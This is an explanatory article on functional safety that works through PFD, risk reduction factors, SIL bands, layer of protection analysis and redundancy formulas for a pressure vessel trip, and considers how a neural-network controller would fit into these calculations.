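# Probability of failure on demand and risk reduction factor for safety functions, and whether they can be estimated for learned controllers

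## Safety functions and the figures that describe their failure

A safety function is an action that brings a process to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. The shutdown valves on an oil platform, the airbag in a car and the emergency stop on a press all perform safety functions. Many of these devices are idle most of the time, so a fault can go unnoticed for months, and engineers want to know how likely a device is to fail when it is needed. They usually express this as the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The risk reduction factor (RRF) is the reciprocal of the PFD. Both terms belong to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Most of its vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

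Engineers developed these figures for sensors, relays and valves, which wear out and have failure records. A neural network can now run the process that the safety function protects, or replace the logic inside the safety function. Whether anyone can justify a PFD for such a system depends a good deal on exactly what the figure means.

### A pressure vessel and its trip

A steel vessel receives gas through a feed line. A controller reads the pressure and moves a control valve to hold it at, say, 10 bar. If the outlet blocks or the controller malfunctions, the pressure can rise beyond what the steel can withstand. The vessel therefore also has a high-pressure trip, a separate device that shuts off the feed.

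*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), lecture material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes a trip of this kind from the offshore industry. A pressure transmitter sends its reading to a logic solver, a small industrial computer, which compares it with a "high high" setpoint. This setpoint lies above the "high" setpoint, which only raises an alarm. In the vessel here, the alarm might come at 12 bar and the trip at 14. Above 14 bar, the logic solver switches off its signal to a solenoid valve, which changes position and lets the shutdown valve close.

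The trip has its own transmitter, logic and valve because a faulty controller is one of the hazards it must protect against. If the two shared a transmitter and it read low, the controller would raise the pressure and the trip would not detect the rise. Real vessels often also have a mechanical relief valve, as the example vessel in the NTNU course notes does, which is a safety function with no electronics.

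A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the gas under pressure. The *safe state* is a condition in which the hazard is absent or tolerable, here the feed valve shut. Shutting a system down is not always safe. Lundteigen's examples include a nuclear plant, which must keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft, which must keep flying to an airport.

A *demand* is an event in which the safety function has to act to prevent harm. For the vessel, a demand occurs when the pressure reaches 14 bar, whatever the cause. Tests and false trips are not demands. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, does not formally define the word, as Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) point out in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*. This matters little for a pressure trip, because the setpoint marks the demand.

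### Ways to fail

A shutdown valve can fail to close, close too slowly, leak after closing, or close when nothing is wrong. A transmitter can read too high or too low. Engineers classify such failures in two ways, and nearly every later calculation depends on these classifications.

Failures can be classified by their effect. A *dangerous failure* impedes or disables the safety action, while a *safe failure* triggers it when it isn't needed. On the vessel, a valve stuck open and a transmitter that reads low are both dangerous failures. A transmitter that reads high is a safe failure, because it shuts the feed unnecessarily, which interrupts production but leaves the vessel in its safe state. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, stresses that the classification depends on how the device is used. A valve that will not close is dangerous on this vessel, but the same defect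 would be safe wherever the safety action is to open the valve. Safe failures still carry some risk, since stopping and restarting a large plant has its own hazards, and an airbag that goes off on the motorway can make the driver lose control.

Failures are also divided by whether they are detected. Diagnostics or normal operation reveal a *detected failure* soon after it happens. An *undetected failure* stays hidden until a proof test (a periodic test meant to find such failures) or a real demand. If the transmitter's signal drops out of its valid range, the logic solver can detect this within moments. A shutdown valve that has seized open gives no sign, because it is open during normal operation. Of the four combinations, the *dangerous undetected* failure contributes most to PFD, since the plant can run for months without protection before anyone finds out.

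Designers can move failures from one class to another. If the shutdown valve needs electrical power to close, a power cut is a dangerous failure. Adding a spring that closes the valve whenever the power goes makes the same power cut a safe failure, but also causes more false trips. Added diagnostics turn some undetected failures into detected ones.

IEC 61508 also sorts failures by cause. A *random hardware failure* results from degradation, such as corrosion or fatigue, and occurs at a random time. A *systematic failure* results from a fault in the specification, design, code or procedures, and it recurs under the same triggering conditions until someone removes the fault. If a technician enters a setpoint of 41 bar instead of the specified 14, the trip will fail on every demand even though all its parts work. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to be the most influential contributor in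 practice, partly because manufacturers leave them out of their published failure rates. The draft third edition of the standard's definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", a difficulty that is acute for neural networks.

### PFD, RRF, PFH and MTTFD

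**PFD** is the probability that the safety function fails dangerously when a demand occurs. It has no unit and changes with time. It is close to zero just after a good proof test and rises until the next one. **PFDavg** is its average over time. The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024) distinguishes the two in its list of terms but notes that it also uses "PFD" for the average, and Lundteigen defines PFD as the average from the start. On almost any data sheet, "PFD" probably means the average.

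Suppose a single device suffers dangerous undetected failures at a rate of one per million hours and gets a proof test once a year. Its PFD climbs from zero to about 0.009 just before the test, and PFDavg is about 0.0044. PFDavg can also be read as the long-run fraction of time the device is out of action, which here averages about 38 hours a year. In almost every year the device has no downtime, but about once a century it is out of action for several months.

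**RRF** is 1 divided by PFDavg, again with no unit. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a function with a PFDavg of 0.005 and so an RRF of 200. If demands arrive once a year, the hazardous event that the function should prevent happens about once in 200 years. The RRF contains the same information as PFDavg, but it is easier to say aloud, and a bigger number is better. Lundteigen also uses the term more loosely, for the gap between the frequency of a hazardous event and the frequency that a company will accept.

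**PFH** is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The abbreviation comes from an older name, "probability of failure per hour", which is still sometimes used. A PFH of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of operation, on average.

**MTTFD**, the mean time to dangerous failure, is the expected operating time, in hours or years, before a component or channel fails dangerously. (A channel is one complete path that can carry out the function by itself.) If the failure rate is constant, MTTFD is 1 divided by that rate, so a component with one dangerous failure per million hours has an MTTFD of a million hours, or 114 years. The constant rate applies only during the component's useful life, and the component will wear out well before 114 years. The number makes more sense for a population, since in a plant with 114 such components about one fails dangerously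 each year.

None of these figures measures the severity of harm. A trip on a small air receiver and a trip on a tank of toxic gas can both have an RRF of 200. PFD does not count false trips, so a feed valve welded shut has a PFD of zero even though it stops production. PFD also leaves out how often demands arrive, so it is not an accident rate. PFH and MTTFD leave out how long a failure stays hidden. Two identical valves, one tested monthly and the other every ten years, have the same MTTFD, but at any given moment the second is far more likely to be stuck without anyone knowing.

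### How often the function has to act

Which figure applies depends on the mode of operation. IEC 61511 has three, as Lundteigen and colleagues set them out:

- In *low-demand mode* the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year. Airbags and most process shutdown systems work this way.
- In *high-demand mode* the function also acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year. Lundteigen's examples are emergency stops on machines and emergency brakes.
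- In *continuous mode* the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, as train signalling does.

For low demand, engineers use PFDavg. When years pass between demands, a proof test has a fair chance of finding a hidden failure before the next demand, so the relevant measure is the share of time the function spends broken. In continuous mode, a proof test has no such chance, because a dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event almost immediately, according to course notes from NTNU. The frequency of dangerous failures is then in effect the frequency of hazardous events, and engineers use PFH. High demand falls between these two modes. IEC 61511 permits either figure for it and gives no guidance on choosing, and Lundteigen and colleagues show that the choice can change how reliable the function has to be. The boundary between low and high demand, set at one demand a year,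 is also debatable, and Lundteigen suspects that the committee picked it for convenience.

The trip on the vessel is a low-demand function if the pressure reaches 14 bar less than once a year. The ordinary controller works every second, so if the plant had no trip and relied on the controller alone to keep the vessel from bursting, the controller would be a safety function in continuous mode, and the relevant figure would be its PFH.

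### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 divides the range of acceptable performance into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the most demanding.

| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | RRF (low demand) | PFH, per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
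| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The single device with a PFDavg of 0.0044 falls in the SIL 2 band, with an RRF of about 230. That classification could be wrong, because the 61508 Association warns that failure rates for similar components often differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction. Tripling the failure rate would raise the PFDavg to about 0.013, which is in the SIL 1 band.

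A function with a PFDavg of 0.1 or higher gets no SIL. The IEC draft sets a lower limit of 10⁻⁵ for PFDavg and 10⁻⁹ per hour for PFH in any single safety system, on the ground that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic and exclude it. Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and 2, because they can combine several protective systems. Railway signalling has little other protection to rely on, and many of its functions carry SIL 4.

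A SIL is also a set of requirements on how people develop and maintain the system. They cover hardware architecture, software methods, tools and working procedures, and they get stricter as the level rises. Some apply regardless of the calculated figure. Under IEC 61511, for example, a SIL 2 function in low-demand mode may use a single channel, while one in high-demand or continuous mode must still work after one hardware fault. These requirements exist because the calculation leaves out some failures, especially systematic ones. The IEC draft explicitly allows a developer who meets every requirement to claim the target figure for the function, even though nobody has quantified the systematic part, so a SIL claim rests partly on evidence of careful work.

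Until the 1980s, plants built their safety logic from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they could verify software well enough to trust it with safety. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, was the industry's shared response to that doubt. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The draft definitions for that edition include artificial intelligence among the classes of software technology. IEC 61511 adapts the scheme for companies that build and run process plants. ISO 13849, the main standard that uses MTTFD, covers machinery. It has separate origins and was already widely used before the IEC published its own machinery standard.

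### What a learned controller is

An engineer writes the rule for an ordinary pressure controller. For example, the rule might close the valve in proportion to how far the pressure is above 10 bar. A *learned controller* also has a rule that turns observations into actions, called its *policy*, but it learns this rule through training, and the rule is usually a neural network.

Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Suppose it receives two observations: the pressure is 0.4 bar above target, and it is rising by 0.1 bar per second. One unit of the network multiplies each observation by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero:

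h = max(0, 1.5 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.1 − 0.2) = 0.8

A final step turns this into an action, the opening of the feed control valve:

opening = 0.6 − 0.25 × h = 0.4

The valve goes to 40 per cent open. A practical network takes in more observations, such as temperature, flow and recent valve positions, and passes them through several layers of dozens or thousands of units each. Every unit does roughly the same calculation. The cut at zero allows the network to represent more than a straight line.

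Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. A program repeatedly runs the network on many examples, measures how bad its actions are, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved them. The measure might be how far the actions differ from what skilled operators did in the same situations, or how steadily a simulated vessel holds its pressure. After enough rounds, the engineers usually freeze the weights and install the controller. A frozen network of the kind shown here, with no memory and no random element, always gives the same action for the same observations. But no engineer chose the 1.5 or the 4 for a reason, and nobody can tell from the weights of a realistically sized network what it will do at 13 bar with the temperature falling without running the calculation.

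Such a network could be used on the vessel either as the pressure controller or within the trip. As the pressure controller, it affects how often the pressure reaches 14 bar, and so the rate of demands on the trip. The trip's PFD stays the same as long as the two share no equipment and the new controller does not create a kind of demand that the trip was not designed for. Within the trip, the network reads a dozen sensors and determines whether to shut the feed, so it is part of the safety function. Each time it fails to shut the feed when it should, that dangerous failure counts towards the PFD.

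## Setting the required risk reduction

Engineers decide how reliable the trip must be before they choose any of its parts. They estimate how often something would push the vessel towards rupture and what fraction of those events the other protection would stop. The trip must then stop enough of the remaining events to keep the rupture frequency at or below the level the engineers accept.

The usual method in process plants is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, developed it in the 1990s with companies such as Dow. Some companies used it to decide how reliable their interlocks had to be, and others used it to choose which scenarios needed a full risk assessment. British fuel depots adopted it after December 2005,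 when a petrol tank at the Buncefield terminal overflowed and the vapour exploded. The Process Safety Leadership Group (2009), a joint effort by industry and the regulator, gave guidance for those depots in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*.

### From the cause to the gap

A LOPA deals with one hazardous event at a time, here rupture of the vessel from overpressure. The team first lists the *initiating events*, meaning the failures or errors that would lead to a rupture if nothing intervened. Suppose the only one is a pressure controller failure that drives the pressure up, and that it happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.

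Next come the *independent protection layers*, each of which could stop the event by itself. The vessel has a mechanical relief valve with a PFD of 0.01, so the valve would fail to relieve one overpressure in a hundred. With no trip, the rupture frequency would be

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

or once in a thousand years. The company will tolerate 0.00001 ruptures a year, once in 100,000 years. That leaves a gap of a factor of 100:

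maximum PFD of the trip = 0.00001 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.01

The trip needs a PFD of at most 0.01, which is an RRF of at least 100. A PFD of exactly 0.01 lies on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen takes the stricter level in such cases. The calculation doesn't account for uncertainty, so a company that doubts the inputs has to add its own margin.

Real vessels have more than one cause of overpressure. The team calculates the rupture frequency for each cause by multiplying the cause's frequency by the PFDs of the layers that would work against it, then adds the results. If a blocked outlet also raised the pressure 0.1 times a year, the relief valve alone would leave 0.002 ruptures a year in total, and the trip would need an RRF of 200. Chambers, who reviewed LOPA studies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), typically finds three to five credible causes in a study,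 but he has seen many studies that took a single cause from the hazard study and ignored the rest. Others analyse every cause separately and design for the worst one. Either shortcut would give this trip an RRF of only 100.

Some of those causes are human errors. Their yearly frequency is the number of times people do the task in a year multiplied by the chance of an error each time. In Chambers's example, operators line up the wrong fuel tank once in 200 attempts and do 50 fills a year, which gives 0.25 errors a year.

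For a safeguard to count as a layer, the Process Safety Leadership Group asks that it be effective, independent of the cause and of the other layers, and auditable, which may require a realistic test. To be effective, it must detect the problem, determine what to do and act in time. The vessel's alarm at 12 bar only detects the problem, but it could count as a layer together with a trained operator, a valve within reach and enough time to close it. HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care may achieve.

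### When the layers can be multiplied

Multiplying the PFDs assumes that the layers fail independently. The second number in the product should be the probability that the trip fails *given that the relief valve has failed*, which equals the trip's ordinary PFD only if the two share no causes of failure. In a podcast for the consultancy Kenexis that discusses IEC 61511 clause by clause, Ed Marszal, a member of the standard's committee, mentions process material that plugs both the relief valve and the trip's sensor. If both were plugged during one overpressure in a thousand, that alone would cause 0.0001 ruptures a year, ten times the tolerable figure, however low each device's individual PFD was.

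The other assumption is that demands are rare compared with proof tests. Multiplying PFDavg by the demand rate treats each demand as an independent, random sample of the device's state. This works when tests reveal most hidden failures before a demand does. If demands are frequent, the first one after a failure reveals it, someone repairs the device, and it works on later demands.

Take the single device from the previous section, with one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, a yearly test and a PFDavg of 0.0044. The exact rate of missed demands, assuming that they arrive at random and that a missed demand leads to a repair, compares with the simple product as follows:

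- With a demand every ten years, the product is about 3 per cent too high.
- With one demand a year, it is about 36 per cent too high.
- With 100 demands a year, the product gives 0.44 missed demands a year, yet the device fails only 0.0088 times a year. The product is about 50 times too high.

The error is on the cautious side, but by the last case the calculation no longer applies and PFH is the right figure. The vessel has one demand in ten years and is tested yearly, so the simple product is good enough.

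### How far the target moves

The required RRF is proportional to the frequency of the cause and to the PFD of the relief valve, and inversely proportional to the rupture frequency the company will tolerate. The habit of rounding these inputs to powers of ten matters more than small changes in them, because each power of ten changes the SIL required of the trip by about one level.

| Controller failures per year | PFD of relief valve | Tolerable ruptures per year | Trip PFD, at most | Trip RRF, at least |
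|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0033 | 300 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The equipment is the same in every row, but the trip would need no SIL at an RRF of 10 and would be on the boundary of SIL 3 at an RRF of 1,000.

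The frequencies of causes and the PFDs of layers are at least estimates of measurable quantities. Companies take them from their own standard tables, data handbooks or the judgement of the study team. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal accepts all of these if the report gives the source of each number. Missing causes are harder to spot. The Process Safety Leadership Group cites a review that found incomplete lists of initiating events in LOPA studies, so the studies may have underestimated how often the protection would have to act.

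The tolerable frequency is a decision that data alone cannot determine. Authorities make it in some countries and companies in others. According to Kenexis, the United States sets no numerical limits and leaves the judgement to operating companies. Norwegian practice is roughly comparable to the vessel. Lundteigen reports that offshore operators there often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape ways, once in 10,000 years, and typically allow a single kind of event a tenth of that frequency. She adds that people find these thresholds hard to set because any number above zero implies that some deaths are acceptable.

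In Britain the required risk reduction depends on how many people the event could kill. Under the matrix in the fuel-storage guidance, a scenario with one death is "broadly acceptable" below 0.00001 a year. The threshold is 0.000001 for two to ten deaths and 0.0000001 for 11 to 50. If a crew of five works beside the vessel, the trip would need an RRF of 1,000 to get below the threshold. A company above the threshold isn't automatically in breach, but it has to show that the risk is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A trip that meets its target may therefore still not be enough if a better one is cheap.

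### Three places for a learned controller

In this calculation, a neural network can be the ordinary controller, the safety function, or an adviser to either, and engineers need a different figure for it in each case.

When the network is the **ordinary controller**, it affects the demand rate, so the team estimates a failure frequency instead of a PFD. This is how often, per hour or per year, the network's errors would raise the pressure to 14 bar, and the team enters it in the row for initiating events. HSE asks designers to consider how ordinary control systems fail, and how often, even when those systems have no safety function.

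When the network is the **safety function**, it needs a PFD, or a PFH if demands are frequent. The vessel's limit of 0.01 covers the transmitter, the logic and the shutdown valve together, so the network can use only part of it. If the valve and the transmitter account for 0.006, the network may miss at most about four real overpressures in a thousand.

As an **adviser**, the network acts only through the operator or another controller. Advice about normal running affects how often they cause an overpressure, and advice on how to respond to the 12-bar alarm affects the PFD of the operator's response. Both effects depend on the probability that the advice is wrong and nobody corrects it. Suppose the network wrongly advises the operator to wait at one alarm in 20, and the operator overrules half of these mistakes. The advice then adds 0.025 to the PFD of the operator's response, or 0.05 if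 the operator stops checking the advice.

Process plants have for years used simpler advisers, such as tank-monitoring software that warns operators when a fill is about to finish or a level gauge seems stuck. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives such software no credit as a separate layer, because it relies on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. The group counts it as part of the ordinary control system and warns analysts to look for operators who have come to depend on its prompts. A learned adviser deserves at least the same suspicion, since people probably check good advice less and less. If an adviser can delay or block the trip, it is part of the safety function, and its errors count towards the trip's PFD.

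### The limits on ordinary control systems

IEC 61511 limits the credit that a LOPA may give to a *basic process control system*, its term for the equipment that runs the plant day to day. The current text is the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). The limits apply to any control system not designed and managed to the standard's rules, including an uncertified neural controller.

An analyst who treats the control system as a source of demands may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 per hour. That is about one failure in 11 years, which most companies round to 0.1 a year, the figure used for the vessel. The limit is at the edge of the SIL 1 band for PFH, so anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 safety controller and must meet the SIL 1 requirements. HSE uses the same limit.

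Engineers often complain about this rule. Marszal concedes on the Kenexis podcast that they have a point, because the rule implies that a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, and real plants do not. He still defends the number, mainly because people can change an ordinary control loop without a formal review. For example, someone may leave a loop in manual mode, which hardware failure rates do not account for. The Process Safety Leadership Group applies the limit even where past performance looks better, unless the whole system follows the standard.

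A team may claim an RRF of at most 10 for the control system as a protection layer. Marszal's example on the Kenexis podcast is a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the flow of liquid drops, the control system turns the flame down to a minimum, which protects the tubes without a full shutdown. The team can claim an RRF of 10 for this action only if the control system did not fail, or if the action is sufficiently separate from the part that failed. If a flow controller's sensor sticks, the controller cannot use that sensor to detect the problem. The standard lets the team claim at most one further layer through the control system when the control system causes the event, and at most two otherwise. A backup controller on hot standby doesn't count as independent, because it shares components and firmware with the first. A backup that ran the same neural network would also make the same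 errors.

Under these rules, if a company replaced the vessel's pressure controller with a network that actually fails dangerously once a century, the LOPA would still have to use about 0.1 dangerous failures a year, so the trip would still need an RRF of 100. The better controller may save money and reduce false alarms, but it cannot justify a cheaper trip. If the same network replaced the trip's logic without certification, its RRF of 10 would leave 0.0001 ruptures a year, ten times the tolerable rate.

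The limits are also only the best that a company may claim. The rate of 0.1 a year is a generic assumption about ordinary control loops, which have decades of use behind them. A new network has no such record, so a company can't claim that rate just because the network replaced a conventional controller. If the network sent the pressure to 14 bar once a year, the team would have to use a rate of 1 a year, and the trip would need an RRF of 1,000.

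A company could avoid the limits by developing the network to the functional safety standards, but the rules for doing so are not yet settled. A draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 on the website of BSI, the British standards body, covers one class of AI software only in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

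## Calculating the probability of failure on demand from hardware failure rates

The trip on the vessel needs an RRF of at least 100. To check this, engineers start from the failure rates of its parts. The transmitter, logic solver and shutdown valve form one channel, which fails dangerously if any one of them does, so their dangerous failure rates add up. Suppose the total is 2.5 dangerous failures per million hours. Diagnostics detect 60 per cent of these almost at once, and the other 40 per cent, or 1.0 per million hours, stay hidden. Technicians test the trip once a year, or every 8,760 hours.

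### One channel with a yearly test

Call the hidden failure rate L and the test interval T. A constant rate means that a working channel is equally likely to fail in the next hour however long it has already worked. The probability that it has failed by time t after a test is then

F(t) = 1 − exp(−Lt)

This assumes that the test finds every hidden fault and that technicians restore the channel to as good as new, so that F drops back to zero after each test. If a demand is equally likely at any moment, PFDavg is the average of F over the interval:

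PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − exp(−Lt)) dt = 1 − (1 − exp(−LT)) / (LT)

When LT is small, 1 − exp(−Lt) is very close to Lt. The failure probability climbs in almost a straight line from zero to LT, and its average is half the final height:

PFDavg ≈ LT/2

For the vessel, LT is 0.00876, so a single device has a PFDavg of about 0.0044. Its RRF is about 228, more than twice the target of 100.

The approximation is always too high, by a fraction of roughly LT/3, which is 0.3 per cent for the vessel. Lundteigen uses it for LT up to about 0.1, where the error is 3 per cent. At an LT of 1 it gives 0.5 when the exact answer is 0.37, and above 2 it gives a probability greater than one. LT for the vessel trip would reach 0.1 only if technicians left it untested for 11 years, but a component with ten times the failure rate would reach it in 14 months.

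Because PFDavg is an average, it can meet a target even if the PFD exceeds that target for part of the time. If the technicians tested the trip every two years, PFDavg would be about 0.0087 and the RRF about 115, which would still meet the target. But the PFD would exceed 0.01 after 14 months and reach 0.017 just before the next test. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) also warn about this in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*. Their handbook describes the PDS method, a set of formulas and data that the Norwegian oil industry uses widely.

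Most proof tests find no fault. Yearly tests of this trip would find one about once in 114 years, so a plant with a single trip can't check L from its own experience. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand's slides for Rausand's textbook *Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems*, gives an example with 25 components that each fail at twice the trip's rate. Yearly tests of all 25 would find a fault roughly every second year.

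### Detected failures and repairs

A detected failure lasts only until someone repairs it. The simplest model has two states, working and failed. A working channel fails at rate r, and a failed one returns to work after a mean down time D, which is a repair rate of 1/D. In the long run the channel must enter the failed state as often as it leaves it. If p is the fraction of time it spends failed, then

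r(1 − p) = p/D

p = rD / (1 + rD) ≈ rD

So the long-run probability of being failed is the failure rate times the mean down time. The 61508 Association gets the same result by adding up working time and repair time over many failures. If repairs take 8 hours on average, the probability is within 5 per cent of its long-run value after one day. For the vessel's detected failures, the long-run probability is 1.5 failures per million hours times 8 hours, or 0.000012.

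Hidden failures fit the same form. A fault that starts at a random moment between tests stays hidden for T/2 on average, and the repair then takes 8 hours, so its contribution is L(T/2 + 8). The probability of a hidden failure rises until each test and then drops, but the *steady-state approximation* replaces it with its long-run average.

Many calculations leave out detected failures, on the *safe-state assumption* that a detected dangerous fault takes the process to its safe state at once. On the vessel, the logic solver would shut the feed as soon as it detected a transmitter failure. The feed then couldn't raise the pressure while the trip was out of action, so the fault would add nothing to the PFD. These faults would, however, cause an extra shutdown about once in 76 years.

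This assumption fails if diagnostics detect that the shutdown valve has seized open, because the trip then cannot shut off the feed and the operators need another valve. It can also fail when diagnostics only raise an alarm, so Hauge and colleagues ask analysts to check whether a detected fault starts a shutdown automatically or an operator has to start it. If nobody acted on the vessel's fault alarms until the yearly test, all 2.5 failures per million hours would in effect be hidden. PFDavg would be 0.011 and the RRF 91, which misses the target.

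If the plant keeps running during repairs, the repair time counts for every dangerous failure, whether diagnostics or a test revealed it:

PFDavg ≈ LT/2 + total dangerous rate × mean repair time

With 8-hour repairs, the extra term is 0.00002 and the RRF drops from 228 to 227. If each repair meant a month's wait for a spare part, the extra term would be 0.0018 and the RRF about 160. The term can be larger for subsea equipment. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a valve in a subsea well has eight hidden failures per million hours, is tested every six months, and needs a month's wait for a rig before it can be repaired. The repairs add 0.0058 to a PFDavg that would otherwise be about 0.018.

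Tests also take the trip out of service. If technicians bypass it for four hours a year while the plant runs, that adds 4/8,760, or 0.00046, to the PFDavg, far more than the 8-hour repairs do. Testing more often shortens the time that faults stay hidden but increases the time on bypass. For this trip, PFDavg is lowest, at about 0.0028, with a test about every four months.

Whether to count this planned downtime in the PFD is partly a matter of convention. The formulas in IEC 61508 include repair time but not testing time. Hauge and colleagues keep both separate from the PFD, because staff who know that a trip is out of service can take precautions, which they can't do for a hidden fault. For example, they can post someone at the pressure gauge with a manual valve within reach.

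### Tests that miss some faults

Proof tests can miss hidden faults, although the calculation so far assumes they find every one. Technicians may test a pressure transmitter by applying pressure directly to its diaphragm, which wouldn't reveal a plugged line between the transmitter and the vessel. A shutdown valve may close during a test but stick in a real emergency because its actuator is too weak to close it against high pressure. Lundteigen adds that a plant can test its shutdown valves one at a time but may never be able to test closing them all at once, as a plant-wide shutdown would require.

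*Proof-test coverage* is the fraction of hidden dangerous faults that the test finds. The rest remain until someone replaces or completely overhauls the equipment. If the coverage is c and the equipment stays in service for a time M, each group of faults contributes its own rate times half the time it can stay hidden:

PFDavg ≈ cLT/2 + (1 − c)LM/2

Suppose the vessel's tests find 90 per cent of hidden faults and the trip stays in service for 15 years, or 131,400 hours. The faults the tests can find contribute 0.0039 to PFDavg. The other 10 per cent contribute 0.0066, because they can stay hidden for up to 15 years instead of one. PFDavg is then about 0.0105 and the RRF about 95, so the trip no longer meets its target.

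| Proof-test coverage | PFDavg over 15 years | RRF | Meets target of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0044 | 228 | Yes |
| 95% | 0.0074 | 134 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.0105 | 95 | No |
| 85% | 0.0136 | 74 | No |

The trip needs a coverage of about 91 per cent to meet its target, and few engineers could justify claiming 91 per cent rather than 90. Its average PFD also rises with age, from 0.0044 in the first year to more than 0.01 in the eighth and 0.017 in the fifteenth.

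Testing more often helps only a little, because the test misses some faults however often it is run. Testing every six months would raise the RRF to 117, but no test interval could raise it above about 152. Replacing the trip after 13 years would give an RRF of 104. A test that finds more of the faults would help more, such as one that raises the pressure in the vessel itself, if the plant can do that safely.

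Another way to account for imperfect tests is the PDS method, which adds a fixed probability, P_TIF ("test independent failure"), that a demand will meet a fault no test would have revealed. If P_TIF were 0.001, the vessel's PFDavg would be 0.0054 and its RRF 186. A fixed probability suits a programming error, which is present from the first day, while the growing term suits corrosion on a part that the test doesn't exercise.

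Operators can also run *partial tests* between the full ones, such as moving the shutdown valve a fifth of the way and back. This hardly disturbs production and shows whether the valve has seized, but not whether it would close tightly. If monthly partial tests found half of the trip's hidden faults, and the yearly full test found the rest, PFDavg would drop from 0.0044 to 0.0024.

### Two channels and three

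Now suppose the vessel has two complete trip channels, with two shutdown valves one after the other on the feed line. Either channel can shut the feed by itself. Engineers write this as 1oo2, for "one out of two". The trip fails only when both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the probability of that at time t is about (Lt)², and the average over the test interval is

PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (Lt)² dt = (LT)²/3

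For the vessel this is about 0.000026, an RRF of 39,000.

Multiplying the rate of double failures by their mean duration gives the same answer. Each channel is down for a fraction LT/2 of the time, and during that time the other can fail at rate L. Either channel may fail first, so double failures occur at a rate of 2 × L × LT/2, or L²T. Two failures at random moments split the test interval into three parts of equal average length, so both channels are down for an average of T/3 before the next test. Multiplying L²T by T/3 gives (LT)²/3.

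Adding a second channel also roughly doubles the rate of false trips. Many plants therefore use three channels and shut down when at least two call for it, an arrangement written 2oo3. One false signal no longer stops production. The trip fails dangerously once any two channels have failed, and there are three such pairs:

PFDavg = 3 × (LT)²/3 = (LT)²

That is 0.000077 for the vessel, three times worse than 1oo2 but 57 times better than a single channel. In general, if k out of n channels must work, the trip fails when m = n − k + 1 of them have failed. Lundteigen and Rausand count the possible combinations of m channels, written C(n, m), and get

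PFDavg ≈ C(n, m) × (LT)ᵐ / (m + 1)

Careless repairs can undo much of the gain. In an example from the same slides, each of two channels has the vessel's hidden failure rate and repairs take a month. If technicians disconnect both channels whenever one needs repair, the downtime adds 0.0015 to the PFD, more than 50 times the contribution from hidden failures. Leaving the healthy channel in service reduces this addition to less than 0.00004.

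### Failures with a shared cause

An RRF of 39,000 is hard to believe for two ordinary channels. A hard frost could freeze the lines to both transmitters, or a technician could calibrate both against the same faulty gauge. When one cause disables several channels, engineers call it a *common cause failure*. The *beta-factor model* treats a fraction β of each channel's failures as shared by all the channels and the rest as independent. The shared failures then act like one extra component, and the trip fails whenever that component does:

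PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)LT)²/3 + βLT/2

With β at 5 per cent, the independent part is 0.000023 and the shared part is 0.000219. PFDavg is about 0.00024 and the RRF about 4,100, roughly a tenth of the figure for independent channels. For 2oo3 the formula is

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)LT)² + βLT/2

| Arrangement | PFDavg if independent | PFDavg with β = 5% | Share from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | – |
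| 1oo2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% |
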